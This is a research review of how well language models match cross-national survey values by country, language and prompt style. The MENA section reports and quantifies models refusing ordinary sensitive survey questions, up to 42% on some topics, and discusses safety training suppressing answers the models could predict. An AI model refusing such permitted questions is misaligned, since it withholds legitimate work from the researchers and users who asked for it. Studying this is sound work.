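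This could matter for the countries at the bottom of the ranking. Fourteen of the 94 questions ask how far something can be justified, from 1 (never) to 10 (always), including divorce, abortion, sex before marriage and suicide. In countries where most people reject these things, the mean answer is close to 1. On some agreement questions, the lowest number means strong agreement, so countries where most people strongly agree also have low means. Ethical values were one of the three topics on which languages with little web text did notably worse, as we would expect from this arithmetic for morally strict countries.

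The 14 questions can't explain the whole pattern. Even if all of them were errors in one country and none in another, the difference would be 15 percentage points. A country with a 30% error rate has more than five times the lowest rate, so the gap between them is at least 24 points. Low means on other questions could add to the effect, but the published rule isn't enough to work out how much. Scoring the same answers by their distance from the survey values, as a share of the scale, would show how large the effect is.

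Kazemi and colleagues also tried thresholds other than 50%. The link with web presence was strongest at about 60% and weaker at low thresholds such as 10%, where almost every language had a high error rate. But all these thresholds are percentages of the survey mean, so they share the same problem. An earlier version of the analysis stretched each scale to run from 1 to 10 and counted a miss of three points as an error. They dropped it because the error rate depended on the type of scale. On a question with three options, for example, neighbouring options end up 4.5 points apart, so missing by one option counts as an error.

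### Little web text usually means little money

With 21 data points, even the strength of the link is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 11% to 72% for the 44% figure, and roughly 43% to 88% for GPT-4-turbo's 72%. The link also weakened when Kazemi and colleagues removed English, Spanish and Portuguese, which are spoken in many countries.

Kazemi and colleagues also left out Mandarin in China, whose error rate in the earlier version of the analysis was higher than its web presence predicted. They had a good reason, since the Chinese questionnaire lacked 18 of the questions, but the exclusion also removed a country that didn't fit the explanation.

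A bigger problem is that all eight languages with little web text come from poor or middle-income countries: India, Myanmar, Kenya, the Philippines, Tajikistan, Ethiopia, Nigeria and Zimbabwe. People in these countries tend to have less internet access, and often less press freedom, than people in Germany or Japan. Their values also tend to differ more from those of the rich countries that produce much of the text in every large language. Any of these differences could produce the same pattern. Kazemi and colleagues say their result is a correlation and that they did not control for income or cultural similarity to wealthy countries.

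Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, ran a much broader test, with 160 WVS questions, nine open-weight models and 59 countries, including Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria, Zimbabwe, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan. The prompts for the main test were all in English and described a person by country and two other traits, such as age and income. They scored the models by comparing whole response distributions using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which avoids the problem with low means because it doesn't depend on how the options are numbered.

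For most of the models, accuracy still rose with a country's income per person, internet use and score on an innovation index, and for almost all of them it rose with the quality of government. Most of these correlations kept their direction when Jian and colleagues removed any one of the 11 topics, so ethical questions alone can't explain them. The scoring rule in the older study probably exaggerated a real difference between countries.

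The difference in this test was much smaller than fivefold. The model with the widest spread in accuracy, GLM-4-9B from China, scored about 0.80 for its best country and 0.66 for its worst, so its answers for the worst country were about 1.7 times as far from the survey as those for the best. The models and questions differ from the earlier ones, but some of the contrast comes from using error rates, which count the answers that miss by more than a threshold. This can turn a moderate difference in distance into a large difference in counts, because many answers in one country can fall just inside the threshold and many in another just outside it.

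Jian and colleagues describe their correlations as diagnostic and don't claim that they show a cause. Income, internet use and good government go together, so separating their effects would require countries that rank high on some and low on others. If the amount of text in the national language were the deciding factor, models would do badly on rich countries with small languages, such as Iceland or Estonia, and well on poorer countries that speak a large language, such as Nicaragua or Bolivia.

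*ACE-Align* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, matched survey answers when told to answer as a person from one of 14 countries with one further trait, such as gender. Before any extra training, the model scored 80.7 for the Philippines and 80.5 for Russia, although Russian has about 3,000 times as many websites as Filipino. Among the three African countries, it scored 77.4 for Nigeria, 74.7 for Ethiopia and 72.9 for Egypt, even though far more text exists in Arabic than in Amharic or Hausa. The African scores can't be compared with the others, because they are based on the WVS and the rest on a different survey, but within each group the order doesn't follow the amount of text in the national language.

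Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, found that the default answers of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 were surprisingly close to the survey values of Mongolia and Slovakia, and concluded that the amount of text is not a sufficient explanation. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Mongolians' answers may happen to lie near the model's default, as Finns' answers do for GPT-4o.

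### Weak Hausa or weak knowledge of Nigeria?

Because Kazemi and colleagues asked each question only in the local language, an error for Nigeria could mean that GPT-4o misread the Hausa, that it knew too little about Nigerians, or that the Hausa questionnaire differs in meaning from the English one. Telling these apart requires asking the same question in both languages, with and without naming the country. Liu and colleagues did this for several larger languages. When GPT-5 answered for China, naming the country in English raised the match from 0.835 to 0.895 on a scale from 0 to 1, and switching that prompt to Chinese added only 0.003. With GPT-4, the switch added 0.047. A recent model evidently gains little from the local language when it reads both languages well, but these results don't show whether the same is true for Amharic or Shona.

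The closest thing to such a test for an African language is a study of Igbo, which about 30 million people speak in southern Nigeria. For *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) wrote 296 questions about kinship, food, festivals, funerals, proverbs and etiquette. One question is how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into exactly five parts. Native speakers checked every question. Eight models answered them as multiple choice in English and in Igbo, and explained a sample of the answers in their own words.

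Uzor and colleagues added ten personas to see whether they would help. Each combined one of five social roles, such as a professor or a widowed woman, with one of two Igbo states, Imo or Ebonyi. In the table, the first two columns average over prompts with and without a persona, and the last compares the two kinds of prompt across all language versions:

| Model | Correct, all in English | Correct, all in Igbo | Effect of a persona (percentage points) |
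|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 99.2% | 98.1% | +0.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.2% | 91.1% | +1.6 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 96.4% | 86.6% | +0.3 |
| AfriqueQwen 14B | 99.5% | 74.4% | −5.5 |
| Llama 3 8B Lite | 96.8% | 64.8% | +0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.3% | 51.5% | +10.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.0% | 46.1% | −2.9 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 73.0% | 28.7% | −8.5 |

GPT-OSS 20B often ran out of space while reasoning and returned nothing, so its figures reveal little about what it knows.

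The personas did not reliably raise accuracy. Only Llama 3.1 8B gained much, and all ten personas helped it. Uzor and colleagues think the persona merely prompted the model to answer more carefully, since the gain didn't depend on whether the persona had any special link to the question. Naming Imo or Ebonyi made almost no difference, but the correct option was the same for both states, so this test could hardly have detected regional knowledge.

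Some models answered far fewer questions correctly in Igbo than in English. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 99.0% to 46.1%. GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the GPT-4o model that Kazemi and colleagues tested, lost only about seven points. If GPT-4o handled Hausa about as well, poor language skill would explain some of its errors on Nigeria, but probably not most.

The models' explanations were far less accurate than their multiple-choice answers, even in English. An Igbo linguist judged 93% of the English explanations to be mainly invented and only 4% to be correct. On the questions in this sample, GPT-4o mini chose the right option 87.0% of the time but gave a fully correct explanation only 2.3% of the time. Gemini had the highest rate of fully correct explanations, at 26.0%. Asking in Igbo made no clear difference to the accuracy of the explanations for six of the eight models, but it made the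 language itself worse for five of the eight. Gemini's explanations became more accurate in Igbo. These judgements come from one person and 59 questions, so small differences between models mean little, but the gap between choosing and explaining is too large to be a result of those limits.

The Igbo questions have right answers, whereas WVS questions are about opinions. A model may give the wrong meaning for the kola nut and still predict correctly that most Igbo speakers consider God very important, or describe every funeral custom correctly and still be wrong about how far people trust the police. The study's personas were also roles within one people, not nationalities. For both reasons, it doesn't show that a Nigerian persona misses Nigerian survey values. It is indirectly relevant to values because a persona can't supply information that a model lacks, and much of the information about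 Igbo culture was missing in English as well.

### What more local text does to a model

Jian and colleagues also came close to a fair test of whether local text matters. They used Llama-2-7B and six versions of it, each trained further on text in Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Serbian, Thai or Turkish. All seven then received the same instruction training, so they differed mainly in how much text they had seen in one language.

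The additional text slightly improved the average match for each of the six language groups. For Arabic, the gain was about 1.6%, with individual countries ranging from a 3.4% improvement for Morocco to a 1.2% decline for Jordan. Llama-2-7B's standard chat version had an average accuracy of 0.64, so a 1.6% gain is about 0.01. The difference between that model's best and worst countries was 0.108, roughly ten times as much.

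Jian and colleagues' result suggests that local text helps but closes only a small part of the gap. Its main weakness is that all six languages have much more text online than Hausa or Tajik. If the benefit grows with the logarithm of the amount of text, as Kazemi and colleagues assume, the same number of added pages would help a language that starts with almost none much more. The result therefore doesn't rule out a larger effect for Shona.

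AfriqueQwen 14B's developers trained it further on African languages, but its explanations in the Igbo study scored 0.10 out of 2 for accuracy, compared with 0.06 for GPT-4o mini and 0.53 for Gemini. This gives little reason to expect that more text in the local language would help. However, the model is small, and a larger one might make better use of the same text.

The change from GPT-4-turbo to GPT-4o also suggests that scarce text isn't the whole explanation. The amount of Hausa or Amharic on the web can't have grown much in the months between the two models, yet the variance that web presence accounted for fell from 72% to 44%. Languages with little web text improved by 10 percentage points relative to the others, partly because GPT-4o made more errors than GPT-4-turbo on high-resource languages, especially for the United States. But the errors for languages with little web text also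 fell, so OpenAI must have changed something other than the supply of text, such as the selection of training data or the way the model splits words into pieces. Both models are now more than two years old, and the link between web text and errors may be even weaker in current ones.

### Thin evidence on sub-Saharan Africa and Central Asia

The seventh wave of the WVS covers only four of the almost 50 countries in sub-Saharan Africa, namely Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe. The data that Jian and colleagues used includes 4,948 respondents from these four. Claims that models fail on "Africa" usually rest on some of them, and the results differ by country. Newer models did well on Kenya, and on moral questionnaires models match African countries no worse than European ones.

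Afrobarometer would allow a broader test of models in Africa than the WVS. Its report *Africans want elections but don’t trust electoral management bodies* (2026) draws on 50,961 interviews in 38 African countries from 2024 and 2025, about ten times as many as the WVS has for the region. *SimBench* (2025), a collection of tests of how well models simulate human behaviour, already includes 213 questions from an earlier Afrobarometer round that covered 39 countries. Many of these questions concern democracy, government and the economy. Models might do worse on them than on the WVS, because naming the country helped even newer models least on questions about institutions. For example, a general idea of African religiosity would not be enough to predict that, in the latest round, a large majority of people reported taking part in elections but a majority distrusted the bodies that run them.

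The evidence on Central Asia is even thinner. In that region, Kazemi and colleagues tested only Tajikistan, with two OpenAI models and a single sample of Tajik speakers. Two native speakers checked the Kazakh questionnaire, but Kazakhstan is not among the 21 pairs. Jian and colleagues included Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan, but not Uzbekistan, and used only open-weight models from 2024 or earlier. Their examples of countries with low accuracy are Egypt, Jordan and Iraq, and include none of the three Central Asian countries.

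Tests of language skill provide only limited evidence on this question. *TUMLU* (2025), a test of language understanding for Turkic languages, includes Kazakh and Uzbek. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, answered 82.7% of the Kazakh questions correctly in Cyrillic script, but only about 68% of the Uzbek ones in either Cyrillic or Latin script. FineWeb 2, a large collection of web text for training models, contains about 1.8 billion words of Kazakh and 1.1 billion of Uzbek. Claude did better in the language with more text in FineWeb 2, but two languages are too few to establish a pattern, and understanding Uzbek is a different skill from predicting what Uzbeks think about divorce.

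Russian may play the role in Central Asia that English plays in Kenya and India. It is widely spoken in Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan and accounts for 4.1% of websites, so a model could learn about both countries without much text in Kazakh or Kyrgyz. If Russian text helps, personas from these two countries should match the survey better than Tajik ones, since Russian is less common in Tajikistan. The WVS already has samples from all three countries, so testing this would need no new interviews.

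## Why do answers for Middle Eastern and North African countries miss?

Models miss the survey values of Arab countries even though far more text exists online in Arabic than in Hausa or Tajik, and models built for Arabic have not reliably beaten general ones. Wrong answers contribute more to this gap than refusals do. Models readily answer many sensitive questions about the Middle East and North Africa (MENA) and get them wrong, especially questions about the position of women. They also refuse such questions quite often, and one proposed explanation for the gap is that safety training may keep models from giving answers they could predict fairly well. Asking in the local language makes the match slightly worse on average, and Arabic prompts also make the answers for different Arab countries more alike.

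### Sixteen countries and 864 questions

*I Am Aligned, But With Whom?* (Zahraei and Asgari, 2025) began the largest test for the region by putting 864 questions to seven models. The seventh wave of the WVS supplied 291 of the questions. The other 573 came from the 2022 Arab Opinion Index, for which the Arab Center for Research and Policy Studies interviewed 33,300 people in 14 Arab countries. About four-fifths of the Index's questions concern government and politics. In 2026, Zahraei and colleagues extended the test to 26 models, including GPT-5. Eight of the 26 are successive training stages of OLMo 3, an open model with two sizes, so the number of independent models is smaller.

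The surveys overlap for only seven of the 16 countries:

- Both surveys: Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon, Libya, Morocco, Tunisia
- WVS only: Iran, Turkey
- Arab Opinion Index only: Algeria, Kuwait, Mauritania, Palestine, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, Sudan

Each model answered with no country named, with a persona prompt ("Imagine you are an average Egyptian") and with a third-person prompt ("How would an average Egyptian respond"). It did so in both English and the country's main language (Persian for Iran, Turkish for Turkey and Arabic for the rest).

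Persona prompts moved models' answers towards the survey answers from these countries, but not all the way. On most questions, the probabilities that a model with a persona assigned to the answer options resembled a roughly equal blend of its default answer and its third-person prediction. On the most sensitive questions, the prediction's share of the blend fell to about 39%, so a model playing an Egyptian stayed closer to its default on the topics where Egyptians are likely to differ from it. Zahraei and colleagues treat the blend as a description, not an explanation, because it did not predict which models gained most from third-person prompts.

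A persona can also shift an answer too far. Mistral, a small open model, disagreed by default with the statement that women are less corrupt than men, choosing 3 on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 4 (strongly disagree). When told to answer as a Moroccan, it chose 1. The Moroccan survey mean is 2.55, so the persona more than tripled the error, from 0.45 to 1.55 points.

On the most sensitive questions, answers for Algeria scored lowest, at 0.532, and answers for Palestine scored highest, at 0.731, where 1 is a perfect match. On a four-point scale, the answers would be off by an average of 1.4 points for Algeria and 0.8 for Palestine. Always choosing the middle of the scale would score at least 0.5, so the answers for Algeria may have been no better than that.

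The ranking is less informative about the countries in between. Algeria and Palestine appear only in the Arab Opinion Index, so their scores cover only the sensitive questions from that survey, while Iran's cover only the sensitive questions from the World Values Survey (WVS). A difference between Algeria's and Iran's scores could come entirely from the questions. Naming a country in the region can still help even if the score after the prompt is low, as Jordan's large gains with newer models show.

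### Wrong answers and refused answers

Zahraei and colleagues classed 29 of the 864 questions as highly sensitive, meaning that models trained for safety often refuse or deflect them. The models refused 23.9% of these on average, compared with 12.4% of the neutral questions. The table gives the average over the models trained to follow instructions, with English persona prompts. The last column covers only the questions the models answered.

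| Topic | Questions | Refused | Score when answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGBTQ+ people | 3 | 42% | 0.58 |
| Other | 4 | 35% | 0.79 |
| Domestic violence | 3 | 27% | 0.84 |
| Gender equality | 8 | 22% | 0.58 |
| Religious tolerance | 6 | 21% | 0.67 |
| Social stigma | 2 | 12% | 0.48 |
| Racial and ethnic tolerance | 3 | 7% | 0.69 |

Zahraei and colleagues then sorted the 29 questions by how often the models refused and how accurately they answered when they didn't. Eleven questions drew many refusals but fairly accurate answers. On nine others, mostly about gender equality, the models answered readily but wrongly. The models had no particular trouble with the remaining nine. A statistical clustering method also separated the 11 from the rest without anyone choosing a cutoff for refusals, but the researchers divided the other 18 into two groups themselves.

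When Llama 3.1 8B was told to answer as an average Egyptian, it disagreed that a pre-school child suffers when the mother works. In the WVS, 77% of Egyptians agreed, 42% of them strongly. The model's answer was clear, but it would have suited many Western countries better than Egypt. Other studies of the region have also found models misjudging moral values in this way.

Asking the models for reasons did not help. In the 2025 version of the study, Zahraei and Asgari had the models briefly explain their answers, and the average score fell for six of the seven. Llama's score fell from 75.8% to 68.8%, and the score of Fanar, a model built for Arabic, fell from 73.0% to 66.8%, while GPT-4o mini's hardly changed. Some explanations relied on stereotypes or Western assumptions, and others avoided taking a position. Answering as an average Jordanian, Llama wrote that it would be relatively comfortable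 with heavy drinkers as neighbours because drinking is often part of social events in Jordan, but 92% of Jordanians in the survey said they would not be comfortable with this.

The table only partly fits the division into two causes. Zahraei and colleagues report that models often refuse questions on LGBTQ+ people but are reasonably accurate when they answer. Yet the average score for these questions is 0.58, the same as for gender equality, which is meant to be the typical case of answering badly. Two of the three LGBTQ+ questions are in the group with many refusals, so the third may be lowering the average. Still, it's hard to conclude from these figures that the models could accurately report the region's views on homosexuality and miss only because they refuse to answer.

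Models refuse questions about domestic violence more often than questions about gender equality, and their answers on domestic violence are much more accurate. But a model may not need much information about a country to answer questions about violence accurately. Egyptians averaged 1.1 when asked how far terrorism can be justified, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). A model that answers "never" for every nationality will get this right without using any information about Egypt.

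### How much of the gap do refusals explain?

A refusal leaves no answer to score, but it is often possible to read the probabilities that the model gave to each option just before it declined. Their weighted average serves as the answer the model might have given. Take the working-mothers question, where Llama put 0.4% on option 1, 28.6% on option 2, 68.6% on option 3 and 2.4% on option 4. The weighted average is 2.73. The Egyptian mean is 1.84, so the score is

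$$1 - \frac{|2.73 - 1.84|}{3} \approx 0.70$$

For the 29 sensitive questions, Zahraei and colleagues found that the probabilities behind the model's refusals were slightly closer to the survey (average score 0.718) than those behind its answers (0.690). If safety training only blocked questions on which the models had no useful information, we would expect the opposite.

The method is reasonable on average but noisy for single questions. When the models did answer, they gave the most probable option 92.5% of the time. But in a check on one model, reversing the order of the answer labels changed a question's score by 0.147 on average, and replacing the numbers with letters changed it by 0.099. Both changes are several times larger than the 0.028 difference between 0.718 and 0.690. Much of this noise should cancel out across questions, and it presumably affects refused and accepted answers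 alike, but it is still a reason not to read much into such a small difference.

The finding also depends on which questions count as sensitive. The lead author labeled the original 29 questions as sensitive, and two co-authors reviewed them. When the team used a written rubric to define a wider set of 222, the average difference between refused and given answers disappeared (−0.000). Comparing whole response distributions on the wider set gave stronger support, with the refused distributions closer to the survey in 15 of 19 comparisons on two measures and 12 of 19 on a third. On the original 29, the counts were only 11, 11 and 10 out of 17, and chance alone would produce 11 or more about one time in six. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that the effect occurs on particular topics and not on sensitive content in general, which seems right.

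If persona prompts make a model refuse questions it could answer well, and third-person prompts release those answers, the remaining refusals should be on questions where the model has poor information. The results fit this prediction. With persona prompts, the probabilities behind refusals on the 29 most sensitive questions were closer to the survey than those behind answers, and with third-person prompts they were further away. Less sensitive questions showed no such reversal. The differences were small (0.27 and 0.17 standard deviations), but a general effect of the wording would not explain why only the most sensitive questions were affected. Experiments on the models themselves also support a role for refusal.

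In that comparison, for example, when GPT-4o mini was told to answer as a Tunisian, it declined to rate how much it trusted people of another religion. When asked how a Tunisian would answer, it chose 3 on a four-point scale, close to the Tunisian mean of 2.9.

Even taken at face value, however, the numbers leave little of the average gap for refusals to explain. Suppose that the models had answered every refused question as their probabilities suggested. With 23.9% of questions refused, the average score would be about

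$$0.239 \times 0.718 + 0.761 \times 0.690 \approx 0.697$$

instead of 0.690. On a four-point scale, that is an improvement of 0.02 points, while the average miss would still be about 0.9. Refusals matter a great deal to someone who needs an answer on homosexuality, where 42% are missing. They don't explain why the answers that models do give are wrong.

Models that rarely refuse can still miss the survey values. GPT-5 refused the sensitive questions slightly less often than the neutral ones. With third-person prompts, it scored 0.756 on the sensitive questions, which means it missed by about a quarter of the scale. Zahraei and colleagues found no other model that was as accurate with so few refusals, and they conclude that the refusals come from particular training methods and are avoidable. In tests by Wedgwood and colleagues, GPT-5.4 refused almost nothing but still left a substantial gap.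 In the same tests, Gemini and Claude refused mostly in Arabic.

Across the 26 models, those that refused more also tended to answer the sensitive questions less accurately (a correlation of −0.61). Refusals may remove the good answers and leave the bad ones, but it is equally possible that weaker models both refuse more and know less. Some missing answers have nothing to do with safety. The rubric identified 71 low-sensitivity questions that the models often failed to answer, probably because they couldn't handle them.

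### Arabic prompts make Arab countries look alike

Asking in Arabic, Persian or Turkish instead of English lowered the score by 0.050 on average, or 0.15 points on a four-point scale. This is a small drop, but many people would have expected an increase.

Answers also differed less between countries in Arabic. All 14 Arabic-speaking countries, including Kuwait, Sudan and Morocco, received the same answer on 46.5% of questions in English and 66.5% in Arabic, even though each prompt named the country.

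Identical answers for different countries are sometimes correct. "Very proud" is the most common answer to the national pride question in both Jordan (91%) and Tunisia (63%), so a model that can give only one answer should give the same one for both. Zahraei and Asgari also found that response distributions in the region are similar in shape, even where average opinions differ. But this similarity can't explain the extra 20 percentage points, because it doesn't change with the language of the prompt.

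The language of a prompt may itself strongly influence the answer. Without naming a country, Zahraei and Asgari asked GPT-4 how important God was in its life. It declined to answer in English and Persian, but chose 10 out of 10 in Arabic and 8 in Turkish. If a question in Arabic already moves the model towards a general picture of Arab opinion, naming a particular Arab country may add little. Their maps of the models' answers fit this explanation. When the prompts were in local languages, the Arab countries clustered together, while Iran and Turkey each stood apart. But Iran and Turkey were also the only countries in the test with a language of their own, so the maps can't separate the effect of language from that of country.

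Translation may explain part of the mismatch. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated the prompts for the 2026 version, and bilingual reviewers rated a sample of 100 questions in each language on a scale from 1 to 5. Persian averaged 4.72, Turkish 4.54 and Arabic 4.29. All three ratings are good, but Arabic, which 14 of the 16 countries share, has the lowest.

A different kind of model shows a similar loss of contrast in Arabic. JEV, from the company TypeSafe AI, can't refuse to answer because it writes no text and only returns a probability for each answer option. In *Calibrated to Whom?*, Asseri and Asseri (2026) had it answer the 24 questions of the Hofstede Values Survey Module as 12 Saudi and 12 American personas, matched by age and gender. In English, the difference between the Saudi and American answers covered 87% of the published difference between the countries' Hofstede scores, in the expected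 direction. In Arabic it covered 62%, and Arabic did worse than English in all eight request setups they tried.

Asseri and Asseri also tested prompts that described the persona in one language and asked the question in the other. Asking the question in Arabic reduced the coverage by 29.5 percentage points, while describing the persona in Arabic reduced it by only 3.9, which may be no effect at all. On two statements about the workplace, the difference between Saudi and American personas almost disappeared in Arabic. One was that employees should never break an organisation's rules, which Saudi personas agreed with more than American ones in English. The study used only one translation, so the wording of the Arabic questionnaire could be the reason.

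This result measures how sharply a model distinguishes two countries more than how accurate it is. The Hofstede scores come from different people and periods, so they are only a rough guide to what Saudis and Americans think today. The coverage figure also ignores some of the ways JEV's answers differed from the published scores. For instance, JEV's answers for Saudis were less oriented towards the long term than its answers for Americans, while the published scores are slightly higher for Saudis. Counting such errors, the mismatch was about 60% of the published difference between the countries in both languages. Arabic therefore weakened the contrast between the countries but did not clearly make the answers less accurate overall. Arabic questions without a persona also did not move JEV's default answers towards its Saudi ones, so the result does not support the idea that language acts as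 a hint.

### Why an earlier study found gains from Arabic

In an influential earlier paper, *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, AlKhamissi, ElNokrashy and colleagues (2024) reported what seems to be the opposite result, that models match Egyptians better when the questions are in Arabic. They paired each of 303 Egyptians from the seventh wave of the WVS with an American of the same sex, age, education, social class and marital status. The model then answered 30 survey questions as each person, using a prompt that also named the person's region, such as Cairo or Texas. Each question had four wordings. The model answered each wording five times, and the most frequent answer counted.

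The score works like the one Zahraei and colleagues used, but it compares the model's answer with that one person's answer and is expressed as a percentage. For the main result, AlKhamissi and colleagues left out every case in which the paired Egyptian and American gave the same answer, to focus on differences between the two countries. An appendix gives the scores for all the answers.

| Model | English prompt | Arabic prompt | Gain from Arabic | Gain with all answers included |
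|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 47.08 | 50.15 | +3.07 | +0.76 |
| AceGPT | 46.15 | 49.49 | +3.34 | +3.16 |
| mT0-XXL | 45.16 | 46.69 | +1.53 | −0.71 |
| LLaMA-2 | 47.95 | 44.67 | −3.28 | −3.95 |

Only AceGPT, which its developers had trained further on Arabic, gained more than one point on both counts. LLaMA-2, which had learned mainly from English, lost on both. Averaged over the four models, using Arabic gained 1.2 points in the main result but lost 0.2 points when all the answers count, so the contrast with the later study is smaller than the main result alone implies. AlKhamissi and colleagues show that Arabic can help a model that has learned enough from Arabic text, mainly on questions where Egyptians and Americans differ.

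Other differences between the studies could also matter. Two Egyptians of the same age, sex and class often disagree, so no model could score 100 against individual people, and a small gain is hard to interpret without knowing the highest possible score. Zahraei and colleagues compared models with national results instead. The models scored against individuals are also much older than theirs. GPT-3.5's gains came from questions on social values, politics and security, and a different choice of 30 questions might have produced a different result.

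The most interesting difference is that the study included only one Arab country, Egypt. Arabic prompts might move every Arab persona towards one common profile that happens to resemble Egypt, the most populous Arab country. Prompting in Arabic would then improve the match with survey values for Egypt and worsen it for others. Nobody has tested this directly, but a study could do so by comparing the effect of prompt language across the 14 countries, with the same models and questions.

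Both studies used Modern Standard Arabic, a written standard that Egyptians don't speak in daily life. AlKhamissi and colleagues expect Egyptian Arabic to improve the match further if the model was trained on enough of it. If they are right, dialects might also help models distinguish between Arab countries, because a question in Moroccan Arabic indicates the country in a way that Modern Standard Arabic doesn't.

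Language did not change the broader result that all four models matched Americans better than Egyptians, with average scores of 59.1 and 47.2. Averaged over both countries, the models also matched people with more education and people from higher social classes better. The real gap for Egypt may be larger, because pairing Egyptians with similar Americans left out much of the least educated group, which the models portray worst. Only seven of the 303 pairs had the lowest level of education.

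### A better average with a worse spread

Zahraei and colleagues, like Wedgwood and colleagues, found that third-person prompts brought the models' average answers closer to the survey than persona prompts did. But the match between whole response distributions got slightly worse, with the distance from the survey rising from 0.435 to 0.451.

The Egyptian answers on working mothers show how both can happen at once. The two model distributions in this table are invented:

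| | Strongly agree | Agree | Disagree | Strongly disagree | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptians in the WVS | 42% | 35% | 19% | 4% | 1.84 |
| Model with a persona prompt | 30% | 20% | 20% | 30% | 2.50 |
| Model with a third-person prompt | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 2.00 |

The third-person prompt reduces the error in the mean from 0.66 to 0.16 points, which raises the score from 0.78 to 0.95. But the normalised Wasserstein distance, which accounts for every answer option, rises from 0.22 to 0.23. The model's answers now cluster around the average Egyptian view and leave out people who hold other views, including the 42% who agree strongly and the 23% who disagree.

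Asking what someone from Egypt would answer encourages a single typical reply, so some narrowing is unsurprising. The increase that Zahraei and colleagues measured is small, and for many purposes the better average outweighs it. A researcher who wants simulated Egyptians to disagree as much as real ones do would gain nothing from changing the prompt.

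## Do models answer with an English-language outsider's picture of the country?

The evidence only partly supports the idea that models answer with an English-language outsider's picture of a country. A model with plenty of text about Egypt or Morocco could still miss the survey values there if foreigners wrote much of that text in English. Told to answer as an Egyptian, it would reproduce Egypt's reputation abroad instead of what Egyptians think. National stereotypes do appear clearly when models write freely, but on survey questions models more often stay too close to their default answers than exaggerate a country's traits.

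The worry about stereotypes goes back at least to 2023, when Durmus and colleagues compared the answers of Claude, Anthropic's model, with surveys from many countries. Naming a country could bring Claude's answers closer to those of people there, but they warned it could also produce stereotypes. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish did not improve the match, as Liu and colleagues recount. In 2024, Kharchenko and colleagues asked five models for advice in dozens of languages. According to *LLMs and Cultural Values*, they concluded that models may store the differences between cultures in English rather than in each culture's own language, which would give them an outsider's view.

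### What would count as a stereotype?

Scarce text and an outsider's picture both predict errors, so the size of an error can't decide between them, but its direction might. A model with little information about a country should stay close to its default answer. A model that relies on a reputation should move away from the default, often too far, because reputations are about what makes a country seem different. The following ratio shows how far an answer has moved compared with how far it should have:

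$$r = \frac{\text{persona answer} - \text{default answer}}{\text{survey mean} - \text{default answer}}$$

Suppose the default answer is 3 and the survey mean is 7. A persona answer of 5 gives a ratio of 0.5, because the model has moved half the distance from its default to the survey mean. An answer of 9 gives 1.5, which exaggerates the difference, and an answer of 1 gives −0.5, because the model has moved in the wrong direction.

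An error with a ratio above 1 counts as a stereotype only if it also matches something outsiders believe about the country. When Mistral answered as a Moroccan on whether women are less corrupt than men, it overshot the survey mean, with a ratio of 4.4. But Morocco has no particular reputation for considering women honest, so this looks like a plain error.

If the outsider explanation is right, countries should also differ more in the model's answers than in the survey. Changing the language of the prompt should help little, because the model would still have mainly the English-language picture to draw on.

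### Moral values in 48 countries

The largest test of which way models err appears in *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, March 2026). The psychologist Aliah Zewail and three colleagues compared models' estimates with a survey of six moral values. Respondents rated how well each of 36 statements described them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely well). The examples below are paraphrased from the questionnaire.

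| Value | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Compassion | People should comfort those going through a hard time |
| Equality | Equal shares for everyone | Society would have fewer problems if incomes were equal |
| Proportionality | Rewards that match effort | Harder-working people should end up with more money |
| Loyalty | Solidarity with one's group | Everyone should defend their country if called upon |
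| Authority | Respect for tradition and leaders | Obedience to parents is a virtue |
| Purity | Sanctity and avoiding degradation | Chastity is a virtue |

*Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes survey data from 90,802 people in 48 countries, which Zewail and her colleagues weighted to match each country's population by age and sex. They then asked versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each country would respond, rather than telling the models to answer as that person. They asked each question ten times and collected 103,680 answers. With 36 statements and 48 countries, that makes six full rounds, presumably one for each model version.

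The models overestimated how strongly people in the United States, Canada and Australia hold moral values overall, and underestimated it for Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Among the six values, they tended to overestimate Care and underestimate Purity. Their estimates across all six values combined were furthest from the survey results for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The conference summary *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) identifies the Middle East as the region that models stereotype most.

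These errors have a consistent direction and resemble a bias found in people, who tend to credit groups like their own with more good qualities than other groups. Dolan says that Zewail and her colleagues had suspected models might show a similar pattern. In that sense, describing Nigerians as less concerned with morality than they are is a stereotype.

A model that merely fails to distinguish between countries could make the same errors. Take invented averages of 3.4 for Canada and 4.2 for Nigeria, and a model that estimates 3.7 and 3.9. It overestimates Canada by 0.3 and underestimates Nigeria by 0.3, simply because both estimates are too close to the middle. More generally, if $E$ is the estimate and $S$ the survey value, then overestimating Canada and underestimating Nigeria always means that

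$$E_{\text{Nigeria}} - E_{\text{Canada}} < S_{\text{Nigeria}} - S_{\text{Canada}}$$

Nigerians probably agree with the statements more strongly than Canadians do. If so, the model has either shrunk a real difference or reversed it, and we can't tell which from the direction of the two errors alone. Reversing it would be much better evidence of a prejudice against Nigerians than shrinking it, which is a failure to adjust.

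The models underestimated Purity across most countries, especially the less Westernised ones. This fits a failure to adjust to each country better than it fits a caricature. A model would make this mistake if it applied one profile almost everywhere, high on compassion and low on chastity. Many outsiders think of Morocco as religious and strict about sex, so a model that repeated this reputation should overestimate how much Moroccans value chastity.

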